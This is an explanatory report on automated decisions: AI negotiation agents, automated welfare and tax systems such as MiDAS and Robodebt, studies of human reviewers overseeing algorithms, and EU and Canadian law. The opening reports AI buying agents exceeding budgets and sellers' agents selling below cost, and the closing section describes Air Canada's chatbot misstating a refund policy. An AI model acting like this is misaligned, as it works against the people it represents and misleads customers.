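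*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also found that stronger models usually won better terms in simulated sales of electronics, cars and houses. Some buyers' agents agreed to pay more than their budget, and some sellers' agents sold below cost. If stronger models have the same advantage in real purchasing, a large company that can afford the best model will gain at the expense of small suppliers using cheaper models, who may not notice.

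A sale can depend on more than price and quality. In Microsoft's simulated Magentic Marketplace (2025), where customers' agents chose among businesses' agents, the customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received. Answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. Human buyers can also settle for the first offer, but a flaw in one widely used model would affect a large share of the market at once.

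Companies have so far been fairly cautious about letting such agents commit money. Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, report that Walmart lets software settle replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin goods without human approval. That goes well beyond the Canadian pilot, which excluded goods for resale. At the shipping company Maersk, the software negotiates freight prices, but an employee approves the final agreement. Pactum says more than 50 large companies run $55 billion of spending through its systems, but it is unclear from that figure how much of the money the software can commit by itself.

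The answer also depends on what a company means by letting an agent decide. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) distinguish an agent's authority (which decisions it may make) from its autonomy (how independently it makes them in practice). If the employee approves whatever Maersk's software negotiates, the software could have little authority and still do nearly all the work. Trumpler and colleagues tested their measure of autonomy in a simulated supply chain, where each company orders beer from the next one up. Overall, autonomy was only weakly linked to costs. More autonomy helped the companies nearer the brewery and hurt those nearer the customer, so a shop may have good reason to have a person approve its orders even if its suppliers no longer do.

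## Automated welfare and tax decisions, 2013 to 2023

Public agencies automated welfare and tax decisions early, even though the people affected can't go elsewhere, because they apply the same rules to hundreds of thousands of people every year. A small company can turn down the terms that Walmart's chatbot offers, even if it badly needs the business, but someone who loses her job can't ask a different government for unemployment benefit. If the government thinks it has overpaid her, it can take the money out of her tax refund.

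*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how Dutch agencies moved *discretion*, the room for judgement that a rule leaves, from officials at the counter to the designers of the system. It identifies three stages. In a *street-level bureaucracy*, officials deal with applicants in person and decide their cases, and computers at most store the records. In a *screen-level bureaucracy*, officials fill in fixed electronic forms and software assesses most cases. In a *system-level bureaucracy*, software handles routine cases from start to finish, and officials look at them only if somebody complains or objects.

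Decisions on Dutch student grants passed from officials to computers in three stages. Officials at first judged for themselves whether an applicant was gifted and poor enough. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one department head who saw a student arrive by car decided that the student could pay for his own education. The ministry brought in computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. But a program that prints decisions needs a fixed list of possible ones, so officials had to sort cases into categories, and the categories then determined what information they collected. By the early 1980s officials mostly pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. From 1986 clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided alone, and in the following decade students began entering the data themselves.

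The people who designed these systems still exercised discretion. To turn a statute into a decision tree, they had to define every vague term in it, much as the hospital analyst had to turn "never run out" into a number. The designers of the grants system did this for the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court rejected their interpretation. Lawmakers also changed the law to suit the automated systems. Until 1990, a Dutch driver could get a speeding fine reduced by proving that a traffic sign had been missing. The law no longer allowed this under the automated system that replaced the old procedure. Bovens and Zouridis found that politicians had approved the individual changes and budgets without openly debating whether they wanted the result.

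### Michigan's fraud findings

In 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced a system called MiDAS. According to FOX 17 (2016), it decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) reports that the state wanted to work more efficiently, reduce fraud and raise revenue, and that the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud between 2013 and 2015.

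Claimants later described the procedure in lawsuits. The program looked for mismatches between their records and their employers', and sent a questionnaire when it found one. If the person did not answer within ten days, the program treated them as having committed fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking after they found work. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount, so someone who had supposedly received $2,000 too much could owe $10,000, including repayment.

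Fraud requires intent, and a mismatch is weak evidence of intent because an employer may have entered the wrong date. An investigator would have had to find some sign that the claimant lied. MiDAS instead put the burden of proof on the claimant and treated a failure to respond as evidence against her.

The designers intended the system to run without human oversight, according to Bridge Michigan. No employee had to approve an accusation, and a claimant could appeal only if she knew about the accusation. In the fall of 2015 the agency said staff would start double-checking the findings. The following spring, the state's auditor general reported that the agency still needed to explain more clearly to people why it was accusing them.

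A review published in December 2016 found an error rate of 93 percent in cases where the computer had made the determination (Associated Press, 2017). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers about 28,000 fraud cases from the same years, and reports that the agency had reversed 47.5 percent of those it had reviewed so far that year. This second group probably included cases in which staff had taken part. A reversal meant that the agency had wrongly accused the person of fraud, but not necessarily that the person was owed every dollar, because people can receive too much through an honest mistake.

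Michigan took so long to correct its automated accusations partly because each appeal dealt with only one case. A claimant who won had her own accusation cancelled, but the rule behind it continued to produce others. In December 2016, Michigan congressman Sander Levin demanded that the state re-examine every automated finding on its own initiative. "We shouldn't have to push it", he said (Michigan Public, 2016). The state agreed to reforms in 2017 and a $20 million settlement in 2022, but the people affected were still waiting for their money in 2024.

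### Robodebt

In Australia, a person's social security benefit for a fortnight depends on what she earned in that fortnight, but the tax office's wage records usually covered a longer period. Between July 2015 and November 2019, under a scheme Australians called Robodebt, the Department of Human Services spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights it covered and compared the result with the income people had reported (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Federal Court of Australia, 2021). If the averaged income was higher, the department suspected an overpayment.

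Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights of the year and nothing in the other 13. The averaging spreads her A$26,000 evenly over the year, treating her as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight. Suppose also that the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200. In the fortnights without work, she correctly reports no income and receives A$600, but an income of A$1,000 would have entitled her to only A$200. The department therefore concludes that it overpaid her by A$400 in each of those 13 fortnights, and she appears to owe A$5,200, although every payment was lawful.

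The averaging was harmless for someone who earned the same every fortnight. But people who claim benefits for part of a year often do so because their work is casual or intermittent, so the method was least reliable for the people it covered. It was also unlawful, because the legislation required the department to consider what a person actually earned each fortnight. The government admitted during the court case that averaging alone gave it no proper basis for claiming a debt.

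The department asked the woman to explain the difference. If she couldn't, it recorded a debt, which it could recover from her later benefits, tax refund or bank account. She had to find old payslips to prove when she had worked, but the department did not need evidence that she had been paid in the fortnights in question. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or about A$4,100 each. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

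Officials devised the scheme, and ministers adopted its objective of saving money. It was part of a package intended to save A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it through Robodebt. Scott Morrison, the social services minister and later prime minister, had said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". False debts count toward such a target as long as people pay them, so the government would not have found the error in the figures it was watching.

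### Warnings before and after the launch

In November 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised the Department of Social Services, which was in charge of benefits policy, that averaging "did not accord with legislation", the legal magazine LSJ reports. Cameron Brown, a former director there, testified that the advice was "as definitive as I've ever seen", according to the broadcaster SBS. There is no evidence that his department passed the advice on to the Department of Human Services, which was developing the scheme.

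In February 2015 officials told Morrison and the human services minister, Marise Payne, that the scheme would need a change in the law. Morrison agreed in writing that the departments should work on the necessary legislation. Less than two weeks later, a draft of the proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was required. The draft did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the way of assessing income would stay the same. Cabinet approved the scheme.

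After the launch, an administrative tribunal repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging. Each ruling settled only one person's case, as in Michigan. The department did not appeal to a higher court, where a loss would have bound it in all the other cases. The tribunal did not routinely publish such rulings, so outsiders could not easily see the pattern. The national Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, looked into Robodebt in 2017 but did not stop it. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). One of them, Serena Wilson of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation. The other, Mark Withnell of Human Services, had misled Social Services officials while they were preparing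 the budget proposal in 2015, SBS reported.

The scheme ended only after people took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In 2021, the judge who approved a first settlement of A$112 million called Robodebt a "massive failure of public administration". He wrote that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation, and he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful.

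A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, then made thousands of internal documents public. It reported in July 2023 that Robodebt had been "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in The Independent, *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*). Former claimants used the documents to argue that certain officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared. The government settled again before any court ruled on this claim, and in June 2026 a judge approved up to A$475 million in further compensation. Most claimants can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment. Some of the money is for people who became mentally ill after a Robodebt contributed to the death of someone close to them. The last payments are due by July 2028.

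The Independent puts the total redress at about A$2.4 billion, but most of that is debt the government cancelled or refunded because nobody had lawfully owed it.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that future systems have a clear path to review, plain explanations on departmental websites, and algorithms that independent experts can access. It also recommended a body with the power to audit automated decisions. Bovens and Zouridis had suggested much the same 21 years earlier, including publishing the decision trees online and letting parliament review them before an agency used them. Publication would probably have exposed Robodebt quickly, since anyone with an irregular income could have worked through the sum above.

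### The Dutch childcare-benefit affair

The Dutch case is often described as an algorithm that ruined families. An algorithm was involved, but it caused only part of the harm.

The Dutch tax authority pays working parents most of the cost of childcare in advance and checks their entitlement later. In 2013, after news reports about gangs that had defrauded the benefits system, ministers and parliament pressed it to catch more fraud. From that year the authority used a *risk model*, a program trained on earlier applications that staff had found correct or incorrect. The model scored new applications, and staff examined those with the highest scores. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority later ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of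 nationality data.

The model therefore affected who came under suspicion, and it made foreigners more likely to be suspected. Staff who received the files did not learn why a score was high. But the model did not determine what a parent had to repay.

How much a parent had to repay depended on the law and how the authorities read it. Suppose a mother's childcare costs €12,000 a year. The benefit covers €10,000 and she must pay the other €2,000, but she can prove only €1,500 of her payments. If her benefit were reduced in proportion to the €11,500 of proven costs, she would repay about €417. The tax authority would instead have decided that she had no right to any benefit for that year and reclaimed the full €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this all-or-nothing reading for years.

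Officials made things worse in ways that neither the risk model nor the law required. In 2014 an anti-fraud team suspected a childcare agency in Eindhoven and stopped the benefits of around 300 families who used it, without first establishing that each family had done anything wrong. The families would have lost their benefits even without the risk model. Parents had to prove their innocence, often without being told which document was missing. Officials also refused normal repayment plans to parents they labeled grossly negligent or deliberate offenders, which pushed some of them deep into debt.

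As in Australia, an insider objected early. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer at the tax authority, advised it to compensate the Eindhoven parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice. The national ombudsman called for compensation that August. The parents were in a weaker position than Robodebt's victims in one respect, because the judges who heard their appeals mostly agreed with the government. The Council of State changed its interpretation of the law only in October 2019, after sustained pressure from journalists and a few members of parliament.

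In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*. The report blamed the tax authority, ministers, the courts, and parliament itself, which had passed the law. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021. His party came first in the election two months later, and he led the next government. The state promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognized as a victim, and it eventually recognized tens of thousands.

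### The case for automation

Officials can also be unfair, for example by paying girls less because they can sew or by looking out of the window to see who has come by car. Software that applies the grant rules excludes such personal judgments. Bovens and Zouridis cite research on comparable agencies, where decisions were legally much sounder when fully supported by software. The economists Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand estimated in 2013 that about 23 percent of applicants for American disability insurance were marginal cases, whose result could depend on which examiner received the file. An applicant can't easily detect the examiner's influence on the result, whereas Robodebt made the same error in every file, which eventually allowed hundreds of thousands of people to bring a single lawsuit.

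Tax offices have had more success with the kind of matching that failed in Australia. Danish employers and banks report people's income directly to the tax authority, which enters it on their returns. A large audit experiment, published in 2011 by the economist Henrik Kleven and colleagues, found almost no evasion on income reported this way and a good deal on income that people reported themselves. The reports cover a whole year's income, which is what income tax depends on, whereas Robodebt used similar records to estimate income in single fortnights.

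Even the Australian matching was useful as a starting point. For roughly 202,000 members of the 2021 lawsuit, a mismatch had prompted a check, and the department had worked out what they owed from payslips, bank statements and other information they provided. They therefore received nothing from the settlement, and the judge saw no strong reason to cancel their debts.

Removing checks is expensive too. When the pandemic arrived in 2020, Michigan's agency chose to pay quickly and accept the risk of paying too much. It overpaid an estimated $3.9 billion, according to WKAR's *Auditor General's report finds UIA overpaid nearly $4 billion in unemployment claims* (2021). Bridge Michigan reports that a previous director had removed the fraud controls on MiDAS during this period. The choice was defensible because slower payments would have left many newly unemployed people without money for rent,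 but the overpayments show why governments want automatic checks.

Errors may persist even when software proposes and an official decides, the compromise that Michigan promised in 2015. In the research that Bovens and Zouridis cite, most of the errors occurred where the software covered only part of a decision, because civil servants relied on it too heavily for the rest. Later experiments on human review have tested this concern.

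## Whether human reviewers keep control: experiments since 2016

Michigan wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud based on its computer's findings, then promised that staff would check the findings. Most organizations rely on a similar safeguard. A human reviewer can fail by approving a wrong output or by overriding a right one. Researchers have measured both mistakes among judges, hiring managers, doctors and child-welfare staff.

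### Why a better machine can lead to worse decisions

Like the manager with 200 purchases to sign, a reviewer has less reason to check a machine that is usually right. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt Aghion and Tirole's model to work out when this loss of effort outweighs what the machine contributes. An organization wants to pick the best of several options, such as job applicants. Its machine identifies the best one with probability *E*. An employee works out what the options are worth with probability *e*, which rises with her effort. (In the earlier purchasing example *E* belonged to the manager and *e* to the system, so the letters have changed places.)

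The best option is worth *B* to the organization. An informed employee would pick a different option, perhaps an applicant she gets on with. That option is worth *αB* to the organization and *b* to her. The machine's choice is worth *βb* to her. If neither finds an option, the organization picks nobody and gets nothing.

Under machine authority, the organization follows the machine whenever it has found the best option and turns to the employee otherwise:

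organization's payoff = *E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·*α*·*B*.

Under human authority, the employee picks her favorite if she is informed and otherwise accepts the machine's proposal:

organization's payoff = *e*·*α*·*B* + (1 − *e*)·*E*·*B*.

When the machine is in charge, her work matters only if the machine has found nothing, which happens with probability 1 − *E*. Suppose *B*, *b* and *β* are all 1 and her disutility from effort is *e*²/2. The marginal benefit of effort is then 1 − *E* and the marginal disutility is *e*, so she chooses *e* = 1 − *E*. In this case she chooses the same effort under human authority, because she likes the machine's choice as much as her own. The table gives the organization's payoff if *α* is 0.8.

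| Machine's success rate (*E*) | Employee's success rate (*e*) | Payoff under machine authority | Payoff under human authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Without a machine, the employee always finds an option and the organization gets 0.80. If the organization puts a machine in charge that succeeds half the time, it gets 0.50 from the machine but only 0.20 from the employee, who solves half of the cases the machine leaves open. The total falls to 0.70 and returns to 0.80 only when the machine succeeds three times out of four. A middling machine lowers the total because the employee puts less effort into every case, including those the machine can't solve.

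This depends on how strongly she reacts. If her effort fell only half as fast, a machine with a success rate of 0.5 would leave the organization's payoff unchanged at 0.80. If her effort did not fall at all, the payoff would rise to 0.90. The model also assumes that the organization can't pay her for effort directly and that she never fails when she works alone. Her choices must also be fairly good to begin with, because if *α* is 0.5 or less, a better machine never hurts under machine authority. The basic version leaves out the errors that reviewers are there to catch, since its machine either finds the best option or finds nothing.

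Giving the employee the final say can restore some of her effort if she dislikes what the machine would choose. Suppose the machine's choices are worth only half as much to her as her own (*β* = 0.5). If the machine succeeds half the time, she keeps *e* at 0.75 under human authority and the organization gets 0.725, slightly more than the 0.70 it gets with the machine in charge. Athey told Miller (2020), who wrote about the model for Stanford's business school, that a company might want people in charge even when the machine decides better, "because that motivates them to pay attention".

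*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a working paper by the management researcher Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, describes an experiment with 181 professional recruiters. Recruiters who had the better of two programs seemed to put less effort into the applications, and judged them less accurately, than those who had the worse one.

### Judges who see risk scores

Many American courts give judges a score that estimates how risky it would be to release a defendant before trial. In Kentucky the score came from 12 questions. For example, the version courts used from March 2011 added 7 points for a pending case and 2 for the lack of a settled local address, according to McKay (2025) in *Who decides*. Judges saw only the resulting rating of low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 a state law began recommending that judges not require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk, who made up about 90 percent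 of cases. Before the law, judges had made that decision in only 32 percent of those cases.

The judges could still ignore the recommendation and often did. If they had always followed it, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who were released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points. It rose by four points, from 63 to 67 percent, according to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organization.

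The recommendation still changed some decisions. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared defendants just below the cutoff for high risk with those just above it, before and after the law. Judges had the same information about risk in both periods, but after June 2011 a recommendation came with the cases below the cutoff. Lenient decisions in these borderline cases rose by 50 percent, though Albright gives 30 to 40 percent in another version of the paper. (This is compatible with the four-point rise, because defendants who paid money bail had also counted as released.)

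Albright argues that a recommendation to be lenient let judges share the blame for a mistaken release with the legislature. Judges otherwise have a reason to be harsh, because everyone can see the mistake if a released defendant commits a violent crime, but nobody can find out whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well. Kentucky's lawmakers therefore gained some authority over bail, although judges still made every decision.

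Albright found that Black defendants gained less than white defendants with the same scores, mainly because judges who handled more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation. The economist Megan Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges treated a "moderate" label as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black ones.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines how judges in Virginia used risk scores at sentencing. These judges also used their discretion, though the scores did affect sentences. In an early summary, Doleac (2019) reported that a score just above the "low-risk" cutoff raised the chance of incarceration by 6 to 7 percentage points. But judges regularly showed leniency to young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend, and in the 2019 version of the paper Stevenson and Doleac noted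 that judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The researchers detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

Some of these overrides reflected disagreement with the score's objective rather than error. Many judges think young people deserve lighter sentences, but the score predicts only reoffending. In simulations, following every recommendation reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people. A reviewer who disagrees with the objective can override it only one case at a time.

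Bail is a better test of accuracy, because judges must by law consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. But nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, therefore studied a large mid-Atlantic city where cases reach judges more or less at random. Lenient judges release some people whom others would jail, and the economists used those people's outcomes to help estimate the missing ones. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70 of 100 defendants, for instance, they compared those choices with releasing the 70 whom the algorithm rated lowest risk.

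Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. When they overrode the algorithm, about 90 percent of the judges did worse than it and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the stronger judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker ones put more weight on demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants shortly after hearing the case of someone else who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. A court that wanted to let only its best judges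 override the algorithm would struggle to identify them from their résumés, because the two groups had similar politics and experience. The one notable difference was that fewer of the stronger judges had worked in law enforcement.

### Managers who hire against the test

Hiring managers also meet the people they decide about, so they have information that a score lacks. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, followed 15 companies as they introduced a test for applicants to low-skill service jobs at 131 locations. The companies adopted the test at different times in different places, so the economists could compare locations with and without it. Workers stayed in their jobs about 15 percent longer where managers had the test results.

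Managers could still pass over an applicant with a strong result and hire one with a weaker result. Those who did this more often ended up with workers who left sooner, even when they were choosing from similar applicants. Data on output per hour, which some of the companies recorded, gave little sign that these managers were accepting shorter stays in return for better work. An interview gives a manager independent information as well as a first impression, and the findings suggest that many managers couldn't tell how little the first impression was worth.

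### Child-welfare staff who caught faulty scores

Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did considerably better. They decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a program that uses official records about the family to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child will have to leave home reaches 18, the program labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop it.

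The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed wrong data, often zeros, into some of the scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used data on 11,802 reports to recalculate the correct scores and compare them with staff's decisions. Staff investigated 66 percent of all cases with the mandatory label, but 57 percent of those labeled mandatory by mistake.

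The reviewers were better at spotting scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of the cases whose correct score was higher and about 30 percent of the others. Social workers' visits to the families supported these choices. Among investigated cases in this range, the county accepted for services more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the rest.

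Staff could do this because they had heard the call and could open the full records, where the information was correct. They had also learned to screen calls before the program existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people who have only ever worked with a score would do as well. The 57 percent figure also means that most families with a false label still got an investigation, though some of them may have needed one for reasons the score doesn't cover.

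### Does the pair beat the better of the two?

A reviewer can do better with a machine's help than alone and still make the machine's decisions worse. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations so that they could combine tasks scored in different ways. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

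The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better, but adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues cite one team that found both patterns with the same experimental design. On photographs of birds, people alone got 81 percent right, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. On fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55 percent right, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at telling when to trust it.

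These experiments mostly resemble the usual safeguard, because in more than 95 percent of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Displaying the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. If the pattern holds, a reviewer who improves decisions will start to make them worse as the software gets better, even if the reviewer doesn't change.

The better of the two is a demanding standard, though, because an organization has to know beforehand which is better, and the winner in a small experiment may have been partly lucky. The comparison also covers only what the researchers scored, usually accuracy, so it leaves out the value of having a person who can listen to an applicant or answer for a mistake.

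Language models have not changed the overall pattern so far. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI and, by 26 October, included 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Only 171 of the results allowed the comparison with the better of the two. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Explanations were now associated with larger gains over people working alone, although other features of those experiments could be the reason. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage, so the finer distinctions may not hold up.

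In a trial published by Ethan Goh and colleagues in 2025, 92 doctors worked through cases about how to manage patients' care. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with ordinary reference sources, but no higher than GPT-4 alone. They also took about two minutes longer per case than the doctors without GPT-4.

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested how doctors perform when a model gives them wrong advice. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, and they received advice from ChatGPT on six cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73 percent on average, and the others scored 85 percent. The trial was small, but its participants had more training and probably more time than many people whose job is to approve a machine's output.

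### Rapid sign-off at health insurers

American health insurers employ doctors to approve denials of payment. In March 2023 the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system at the insurer Cigna called PXDX. It checks each test or treatment against a list of those Cigna accepts for the patient's diagnosis, and a company doctor then signs the denials in batches. According to internal records cited in the report, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

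Cigna disputed the report. It described PXDX as simple sorting technology, not AI, and said the reviews took place after treatment, so they kept nobody from getting care. Patients who sued in California claim that the company broke its duty to review each case properly. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the lawsuit continue, which means only that those claims could succeed if the patients' allegations are true.

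The dispute over UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, is about pressure on reviewers. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need nursing home care after leaving hospital. Former employees told the medical news site STAT in 2023 that managers wanted actual stays to be within 1 percent of the prediction, which is less than five hours for a 20-day stay.

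The families of two patients who had died sued that November. They allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement, and that more than 90 percent of appealed denials were reversed. Even if correct, that figure wouldn't be the error rate for all denials, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. UnitedHealth says the program helps plan care and that medical directors make the coverage decisions under Medicare's rules. In February 2025 a judge dismissed several claims but allowed the breach of contract claims to proceed.

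A US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's insurance arm had refused 10.9 percent of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7 percent in 2022. The company was automating more of its reviews in those years, but the two rates alone can't show how much of the increase nH Predict caused.

### Whether to require a reviewer at all

Many laws and policies now require human oversight of automated decisions. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that they can do harm. He argued that people mostly can't notice and correct a tool's errors, which is what the policies require. He also argued that the promise of review makes a flawed tool look acceptable, so an agency can adopt software it couldn't otherwise defend. When something goes wrong,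 the blame can fall on a clerk with little real control rather than on whoever chose the tool.

Most of the evidence on judges and hiring managers supports the first point, and the main evidence against it comes from Allegheny County. If software alone had decided, the county would have investigated every family with a false "mandatory" label and missed many of the children whose scores were too low. The best tenth of bail judges also contributed something the algorithm could not. An agency that dropped human review because most reviewers perform poorly would lose these corrections too.

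Green's proposal allows for such cases. He would require an agency to show in advance that a tool is suitable and that its staff can oversee it, and then to submit that evidence for public review. Allegheny County learned how well its staff oversaw its software only because the software malfunctioned and the county let researchers study the consequences.

The successes and failures suggest that a reviewer needs time to open the file, which some officials call unaffordable and which 1.2 seconds does not allow. She also needs information that didn't come through the machine. A hotline worker who saw only the score and the faulty zeros behind it would have had no reason to object. And she must be able to disagree without much difficulty. Allegheny's staff needed permission to drop a mandatory case and still dropped about a third of them, so a modest hurdle does not rule out disagreement, but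 a target of staying within 1 percent of the prediction would leave almost nothing to review. Even these conditions are not enough if she is bad at the task, as many hiring managers seem to have been.

An organization can test whether its reviewers keep control by planting errors, as the researchers in Pakistan did. Airport security services have long used software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to check whether screeners notice them. An insurer could similarly plant a few hundred wrongful denials each month, provided it withdrew them before any letters went out.

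## Law on automated decisions since 2018

A law that requires a human decision needs a test for whether a human has made one. The best-known attempt at such a test is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. An organization may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards allows it, or if the person has explicitly agreed. When the organization relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person request human intervention, express a view, and contest the decision.

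The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, because an organization could have an employee click "approve" and claim that a person had decided. European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that an approval counts only if the employee has the authority and competence to change the result and their involvement is more than a token gesture. The German credit agency SCHUFA argued instead that it made no decisions at all.

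### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

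The German court that referred the case had found that a low score leads banks to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". The Court of Justice therefore ruled that calculating the score is itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, OQ could not have obtained an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have owed her one and the bank generally would not have had the information.

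In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank had formal authority over the loan and SCHUFA had much of the real authority. The Court attached the legal duties to real authority. Whether a score counts as a decision therefore depends on how lenders use it (Verfassungsblog 2023). Suppose one bank rejects 98 of every 100 applicants who score below 600, while another has its staff read the applicants' payslips and rejects 60. The score is almost certainly a decision at the first bank and may not be one at the second, even though SCHUFA calculated it the same way for both. The Court did not specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score for it to count as a decision.

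The Court also read Article 22 as a general prohibition that applies even if nobody objects. National law can still permit credit scoring, but the German court seriously doubted that German law did so properly, because it regulated the use of scores and not their calculation.

Like OQ, a customer in Austria had difficulty getting an explanation of an automated credit assessment. A mobile phone operator had refused her a contract costing €10 a month because of the assessment, which Dun & Bradstreet Austria carried out. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, explains that the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be better to tell her how different data would have changed the result.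 For example, the company could tell her that she scored 590, needed 600, and would have scored 615 without one unpaid bill. She could then check the bill and dispute it.

A company that considers some of this information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. SCHUFA had been able to decide this itself.

### A chatbot's promise and a program's mistake

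Much of what software does is not a decision about a person, and courts have applied older law to it. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

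In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims case in British Columbia, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for the tribunal in February 2024, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected the idea. He found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to know that one part was less reliable than another. He awarded the customer C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

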